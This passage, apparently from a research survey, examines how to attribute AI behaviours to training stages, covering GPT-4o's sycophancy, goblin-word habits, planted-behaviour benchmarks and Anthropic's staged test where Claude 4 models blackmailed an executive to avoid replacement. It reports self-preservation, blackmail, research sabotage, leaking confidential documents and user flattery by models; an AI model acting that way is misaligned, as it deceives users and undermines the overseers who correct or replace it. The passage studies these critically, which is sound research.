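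The investigators then compared responses from RL training that answered the same task with and without creature words. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but as mentions increased during training with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy training, and that SFT on the models' own responses could have reinforced it. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

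All of this evidence is correlational. The Nerdy prompt asks for playful language, and people who choose it may talk about fantasy more often, so the concentration of goblins there doesn't by itself show that the reward caused it. The score comparison is stronger evidence because it holds the task fixed. But a response with a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may favor those. Replacing only the creature in each response and scoring it again would test this. The parallel rise with and without the Nerdy prompt fits OpenAI's explanation, but another reward or dataset could have caused both increases.

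Goblin mentions fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. This is weak evidence about training, because Nerdy produced two-thirds of the mentions and removing it would reduce them even if the model stayed the same. GPT-5.5 is more informative because it never launched with Nerdy, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. The habit therefore doesn't require the Nerdy prompt, but GPT-5.5 could have learned it from a reward, SFT data or both.

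OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but it does not report testing either change alone. The Nerdy reward very probably contributed to the habit, but without those results there is no basis for saying how much of it came from the reward and how much from reused responses.

### GPT-4o's sycophancy

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum.

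OpenAI's fuller account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. This update included changes in how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and newer data, among them a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI suspected that together they had made the model sycophantic. It believed that they had weakened the influence of its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

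For example, suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the rating-based reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the rating-based reward has the rest, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points overall. If the main reward's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. An analyst who removes one reward therefore has to specify whether the other rewards take over its weight, just as when removing a dataset from a mixture.

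OpenAI's account suggests an interaction between the changes, but the published evidence doesn't establish one. The company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so a change could look beneficial and still make the model more sycophantic. For example, three changes that each raised sycophancy by 4 points would together raise it by 12 without any interaction. Telling an interaction from a simple sum would require sycophancy scores for models with each change alone. OpenAI published no such scores and described its explanation as an early assessment.

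### BehaviorTrace

Researchers can check an attribution method more easily if they plant the behavior themselves. BehaviorTrace, a set of tests that Nautiyal released in October 2026, plants a behavior using the experiment described earlier, in which extra rewards during RL taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer a nonsense word with a code. Before RL, the model went through SFT on ten examples of the code.

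To check whether the rewarded responses mattered, Nautiyal retrained the model without them. The share of test prompts that produced the code fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs with different seeds, whereas removing the same number of other responses at random left that share unchanged. With only 20 test prompts, a fall of 0.15 is a difference of three answers, but the contrast with random removal appeared in all three runs. This check used a closely related earlier setup, in which the extra reward continued throughout training instead of stopping early.

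Without the extra rewards, the model in the first run still produced the code on about 65% of the test prompts, because SFT had already taught the association. The extra rewards accounted for the other 35 points. But without SFT, the model might never have produced the code, leaving nothing to reward. So the 35 points measure the reward's effect on a model that had already learned some of the behavior.

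The attribution methods tried to find the rewarded responses without retraining. The table gives the proportion of their top-ranked responses that had really received the extra reward:

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method that looked for the code | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Such scores mostly reflect which steps trained the model at all. Among those steps, every method performed about as well as chance. Each gave all the responses in a step the same score, so it couldn't distinguish the rewarded ones from the rest.

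Scoring each response separately gave unstable results. For one checkpoint, a method ranked responses with the code above those without it 62% of the time, which seemed better than guessing, but this fell to 53% with a new set of responses from the same checkpoint. Ranking responses by the probability the model assigned them worked at least as well as the gradient methods, because by then the model nearly always produced the code.

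The clearest positive result came from the gradient of the code's own tokens. It pointed in the expected direction for all three seeds when Nautiyal built the target from real responses, but not when the target was an artificial sentence. Scoring individual words might therefore work for a habit like mentioning goblins, but sycophancy is harder because it can be spread across a whole response.

### Changing only the reward

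A developer can repeat a run with a different reward instead of tracing individual responses. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained pairs of small models from the same starting weights on the same prompts. Each model wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model scored them. Each pair's two judges differed only in their favorite animal, which came from a system prompt or from fine-tuning.

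Although the lists didn't have to mention an animal, the trained models' preferences moved toward their own judge's favorite in 17 of 46 usable combinations of model, judge, list type and animals. Kim and Choi then split the scores into a part the two judges shared and a part on which they differed. In the two combinations they tested, training on the shared part alone eliminated the effect, which is direct evidence that the difference in reward caused the difference in preferences. But the effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7% and barely affected the models' answers. Training with judges that favored rude or harsh answers did change the models' answers.

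The paired run was necessary because both models also changed in ways unrelated to animals, and these changes varied more than the animal effect. Anyone comparing just one model before and after RL could easily have attributed them to the judge's favorite animal. A search for suspicious words, like the one that found the goblins, would also have failed, because the judges favored syllables that shared letters with the animal's name, or numbers of a certain size.

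After the first update, the two models in a pair write different responses, so these comparisons measure the total effect of changing the reward, including the effect of training on different responses. They can also isolate parts of a reward. Kirouane and Petrocheilos designed four RL runs with the same prompts, number of steps and seed. Three used different combinations of reward terms, and the fourth was the random-reward control mentioned earlier. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses a stricter control, in which a second model receives the same rewards as the first at the same times, so only the first model's responses affect the reward.

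### Two objectives and two datasets

For fixed data, the simplest way to separate the effects of the objective and the data is to train four models from the same checkpoint, one for each combination of two objectives and two datasets. Comparing two models that differ only in objective gives the effect of the objective for that dataset, and comparing two that differ only in dataset gives the effect of the data for that objective.

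Blank and colleagues made both kinds of comparison for sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B. SFT on the accepted responses from the DPO data increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other objectives that contrast accepted with rejected responses produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, so the increase doesn't depend on DPO's formula. The data also mattered, as swapping the accepted and rejected responses had shown. In Tülu 3 8B, DPO on the original data slightly reduced sycophancy. DPO on the same prompts, but with responses from the two Qwen models used for Olmo, more than doubled it.

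SFT never uses the rejected responses that DPO learns from, so the two methods differ in the information available to the model as well as in the objective. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem in its comparison of six objectives on the same tasks. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, jailbreaks worked about equally well against all the models, but after 200,000 to 400,000 they worked best against those trained with SFT or DPO. Some objectives, unlike SFT, also used unsafe responses as rejected examples, which may explain part of the difference.

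Comparing objectives is fairer when they all learn from preference pairs. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) made pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model under three objectives: DPO, the related method SimPO, and PPO, a form of RL that first trains a reward model on the pairs. When the supportive responses were labeled as preferred, the model's support for immigration rose by 53 points under DPO, 15 under SimPO and 0 under PPO. With the labels reversed, support fell by only 2 points under PPO.

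An analyst who tested only PPO would conclude that the choice of data hardly mattered, while one who tested only DPO would conclude the opposite. PPO includes a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and when Bhatia and colleagues weakened it, the model's positions changed more. The PPO result therefore applies only with a penalty of a certain strength.

Two differences between RL and SFT are that RL uses the model's own responses and that it can push down the probability of bad ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, separated these with four training methods:

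| | Learns only from good responses | Also learns from bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed responses** | SFT | SimPO |
| **Model's own responses** | RL that ignores wrong answers | Ordinary RL |

Shenfeld and colleagues found that models learning to answer science questions forgot less of what they already knew when trained on their own responses, and that learning from bad responses made little difference. They also found that SFT on an RL-trained model's responses preserved earlier abilities as well as RL did, which agrees with the replay experiments by Sheng and colleagues. For sycophancy, Blank and colleagues' results suggest that most of the increase depended on contrasting accepted with rejected responses, so which part of an objective matters can depend on the behavior.

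To apply the same design to a suspect reward, a developer would first run RL with and without it and save the responses from both runs. The developer would then train fresh copies of the model with SFT on one set of responses or the other, followed by RL with or without the reward. Results from the four final models would fill in a table like the one for the catchphrase. This takes six RL runs and two SFT runs, not counting repeats with other seeds. That is practical for a small model, but for a large one a developer might have to just remove the reward and keep the data, which measures only the direct effect.

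## Did pretraining or post-training cause it?

Before a developer can test whether a particular reward caused a behavior, it has to narrow the search to rewards. When Claude 4 models blackmailed people in staged tests, Anthropic first had to find out whether the behavior came from pretraining or post-training.

### The blackmail test

In Anthropic's 2025 test, the model plays Alex, an AI that handles a fictional company's email and has the goal of promoting American interests. Alex reads that an executive is having an affair and is about to replace Alex with a model that has different goals. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive over the affair in 96 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 79. When the emails contained neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals, none of the 16 models in the study blackmailed anyone. Anthropic wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like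 the only way out and refined it on two of its own models, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

1. Safety training accidentally rewarded the behavior.
2. Other post-training, such as training for capabilities, generalized badly.
3. Safety training left gaps, and in situations it didn't cover, the model fell back on expectations from pretraining.

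They now think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety data Anthropic used to train Claude 4 were chat conversations without tools, but Alex could send emails. On this account, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted the way it expected an AI in that kind of story to act. Kutasov and colleagues think it most likely learned those expectations from science fiction.

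Anthropic's public statement was more definite. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, an essay critical of the company, quotes Anthropic as tracing the blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The headline of Leistner's (2026) news report, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, narrowed this to stories. One could accept that the behavior came from pretraining and still doubt both versions, because pretraining text also contains plenty of blackmail between people, and an affair and a deadline suggest a blackmail plot whether or not the main character is an AI.

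### Anthropic's experiments

One experiment changed the AI's name in a related scenario that gives the model a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, although it still misbehaved often as Claude. Some of the effect of safety training therefore depends on the model identifying with the Claude character. But the experiment doesn't show what causes the additional misbehavior when that identification weakens. The cause could be an expectation the model learned from fiction or a habit of pursuing goals that it learned in capability training.

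Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the expectations. They trained a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it SFT on a small set of general chat transcripts. None of the stories targeted blackmail. With a large set of documents that emphasized stories, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents.

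In a third group of experiments, they left pretraining unchanged and gave Claude Sonnet 4 more SFT. The results below are averages over three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime), so they aren't comparable with the 65%.

| Additional SFT data | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15% |
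| Similar scenarios, with responses that reason about ethics | About 3% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

Finally, they took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on constitutional documents, and ran RL in environments that target harmlessness. The versions that behaved better before RL still behaved better after it, and alignment improved even in the version without the documents. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research, adds that in a scaled-down run of alignment training, the rate of misaligned behavior fell only slightly and soon leveled off.

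### Reasoning from a remedy to a cause

A remedy that works at one stage doesn't show that the stage caused the fault. If the documents divided the odds of blackmail by eight, they would cut a rate of 65% to 19% whether the 65% came from pretraining, RL or both. Given the SFT results, inferring the cause from the remedy would also lead us to blame pretraining because the documents worked and post-training because the ethical advice worked.

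Training on reasons works better than training on examples alone, but that doesn't show which stage caused the behavior either. In an experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy, responses rewritten to explain why a model's continued operation matters also taught self-preservation most effectively. Explaining the reasons seems to be a powerful way to teach a model good or bad behavior, wherever its earlier behavior came from.

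The 65% is more informative than the fall to 19%. It comes from a base model given a little SFT and no RL of its own, so a model can blackmail at a high rate without Anthropic's full post-training. This is probably the best evidence for the company's conclusion. But the chat transcripts came from one of Anthropic's production RL runs. If a model already shaped by RL wrote them, they could have passed on a trait, as Gemini's responses did in Google DeepMind's experiment. Repeating the test with transcripts from an unrelated source would settle whether they did. Even if pretraining alone can produce a high rate, later training may have raised it further in the finished models.

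Kutasov and colleagues argue that the RL results rule out the first two explanations, because alignment improved during RL. This is reasonable evidence against an accidental reward in the harmlessness environments, at least for a smaller model. It is very weak evidence about capability training, because these runs left out the capability environments. A direct test would be to run RL from the same starting model with and without those environments. Kutasov and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison for any suspect environment, but their published experiments don't include it.

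The third explanation combines two claims, that safety training had a gap and that the behavior seen in that gap came from pretraining. The second doesn't follow from the first. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers used fine-tuning to make GPT-4o misaligned, then trained it on helpful and harmless conversations. The more of these conversations it was trained on, the better it did on the standard test, but it still gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding. Those answers came from the earlier fine-tuning, which the safety training had only partly corrected. If Claude's safety training had a gap for tool use, the behavior seen there could likewise have come from capability training.

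The behavior of later models doesn't show which explanation is right. According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test, but the company changed its documents, SFT data and RL environments over that period. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were also trained on scenarios that resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios.

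### Blame for training that never took place

Saying that a gap in the training data caused the blackmail means comparing Claude 4 with a model that Anthropic didn't train, so anyone making the claim needs to specify how that model would have been trained. Claude 4's chat data left a gap compared with a recipe that includes safety data with tools, but it may have reduced blackmail compared with no safety training at all.

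More than one missing dataset can also qualify as the gap. Suppose that the blackmail rates for four recipes are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Safety data for chat only | Safety data for chat and tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary pretraining text** | 60% | 5% |
| **With added stories about good AI** | 20% | 2% |

The model in the top left blackmails in 60% of runs. Adding the tool data would lower the rate by 55 points and adding the stories would lower it by 40, so each omission looks like a major cause. If the developer had included the tool data, leaving out the stories would have raised the rate by only 3 points. One could therefore describe the failure as a gap in post-training or in pretraining, and measurements alone give no reason to prefer either description.

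Practical considerations can guide the choice of a reference training recipe. Anthropic already did safety training and was building models that act through tools, so a recipe with safety data for tool use is a natural reference for asking what the company should have done differently. Few people in 2025 would have expected a developer to add hundreds of millions of tokens of stories about well-behaved AI. But that is a judgment about what was foreseeable, and it doesn't make the lack of those stories any less of a cause.

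Methods that rank training examples can't find a gap in the training data, because missing examples aren't in the ranking. Someone has to propose the missing data and estimate the effect of adding it. Kutasov and colleagues came closest to this when they added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to their harmlessness environments. The user's requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful, but the model improved faster on the three tests. This supports the gap explanation more directly than the stories do, but the effect was small, and the experiment doesn't show how much of Claude 4's blackmail the gap explains.

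### Changing the pretraining data

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of pretraining by varying the data mixture. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, including midtraining. One mixture was ordinary text, and another left out documents a filter had flagged as related to AI. The others included synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and makes either the aligned or the misaligned choice. All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, based on Olmo 3's data.

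The main test has 2,671 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action when the prompt described it as an AI.

| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 41.0% | −3.7 |
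| AI-related text filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% | +0.5 |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | +3.2 |
| Aligned AI added in midtraining | 6.0% | 20.2% | +14.2 |
| Aligned AI added at the very end | 0.9% | 14.4% | +13.5 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | −24.0 |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining | 67.2% | 46.8% | −20.4 |
| Misaligned AI added at the very end | 73.5% | 47.5% | −26.0 |

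Pretraining clearly mattered, because post-training only narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from about 73 points to 35. The documents about aligned AI also helped on 1,503 textbook questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. After post-training, the rate on those questions was 9.6% with the documents about aligned AI and 38.8% with ordinary text.

The effect of post-training depended on the earlier data, as it did with DPO in the experiment by Lu and colleagues. Post-training lowered misaligned choices by 26 points in one model and raised them by 14 in another. Tice and colleagues attribute the increases to a mismatch, because the safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with dangerous requests and toxicity rather than deception or the pursuit of power. The estimate also depends on the prompt. When the prompt didn't describe the model as an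 AI assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34.9% of the time after post-training, which would change the estimated effect of post-training from −3.7 points to −9.8.

A small amount of data near the end of pretraining did almost as well as a large amount spread throughout. The model trained on documents about aligned AI throughout pretraining got about 5.5 billion tokens of them, while the model trained on them at the very end got 0.5 billion. When the prompt asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, their rates were 9.3% and 9.4%. Developers can therefore train an existing base model on these documents instead of pretraining a new one. The result doesn't prove that late data are more potent, because no model was trained on 0.5 billion tokens spread throughout, and that might have been enough too. Minder and colleagues, who kept the amount equal, found that value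 reflections in midtraining alone didn't help on moral dilemmas.

The results for documents about misaligned AI are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that evil AI in pretraining text causes misalignment. Adding these documents late left the model somewhat worse than ordinary text did, even after post-training. Adding them throughout made the base model worse but the post-trained model 14 points better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues proposed for text from 4chan. But the misalignment rate had already fallen sharply early in midtraining, while the model was still seeing the same proportion of these documents, and Tice and colleagues have no explanation for that. Each mixture also had only one pretraining run, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

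### How far the two studies agree

In both studies, documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned behavior, and the benefit persisted through later training. Tice and colleagues' results also fit Anthropic's idea of a gap, because safety training on other subjects barely changed how the ordinary model handled questions about power and deception.

Kutasov and colleagues found stories effective, but Tice and colleagues got poor results from two sets of stories about virtuous AI. Tice and colleagues got much better results from documents written around the test questions, with about 2,800 for each question. They acknowledge that the documents' similarity to the test may explain much of this success. Their models may also have been too small to learn general lessons from a plot.

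Neither study shows that stories about evil AI caused Claude's blackmail. Anthropic added stories about good AI without removing the ones about evil AI. Tice and colleagues did remove text, and the rate of misaligned choices after post-training fell from 41.0% to 31.4%, but their filter flagged more than 9% of the pretraining data, including neutral articles about AI companies and machine learning. They also tested whether models choose the misaligned one of two written options, which is very different from writing a threat in an email.

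The idea that models revert to pretraining has mixed support as well. Tice and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning their finished models on another 728 million tokens of code and multiple-choice questions, and the original tendencies did not return. This result doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim, which is about unfamiliar situations rather than further training.

### The case for blaming post-training

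The 16 models' blackmail rates ranged from about 0% for Llama 4 Maverick to 96%. Their developers all train on large amounts of internet text, which presumably includes many of the same stories about AI, so the stories alone can't explain the blackmail. Differences in post-training are an obvious possible explanation, but the models also differed in size and pretraining data, and Anthropic had refined the scenario on Claude.

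Several experiments show that post-training can produce this kind of behavior. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more RL from human feedback. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic examples of tool use made it more likely to leak confidential information, and removing the harmful actions from the data made little difference. This result is close to Anthropic's second explanation, although the blackmail rate stayed below 3%. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* similarly found that training a model on responses that are appropriate in their original context can make it behave badly in others.

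Even training meant to improve a model's character can have this effect. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes using RL to train gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three versions of a set of rules. The original model gave subtly misaligned answers 1.0% of the time, while the trained models did so between 15.0% and 40.5% of the time. Two of the trained models forwarded confidential documents to an outside address in a scenario where the original model had declined, though none resorted to blackmail.

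Good pretraining doesn't prevent such damage. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four of the main mixtures produced emergent misalignment, including the one with documents about aligned AI throughout. So a misaligned model doesn't prove that its pretraining was bad. Claude 4's high blackmail rate after light SFT still makes pretraining the more likely main source. But Anthropic can't say how much post-training contributed without a comparison that adds only capability training.
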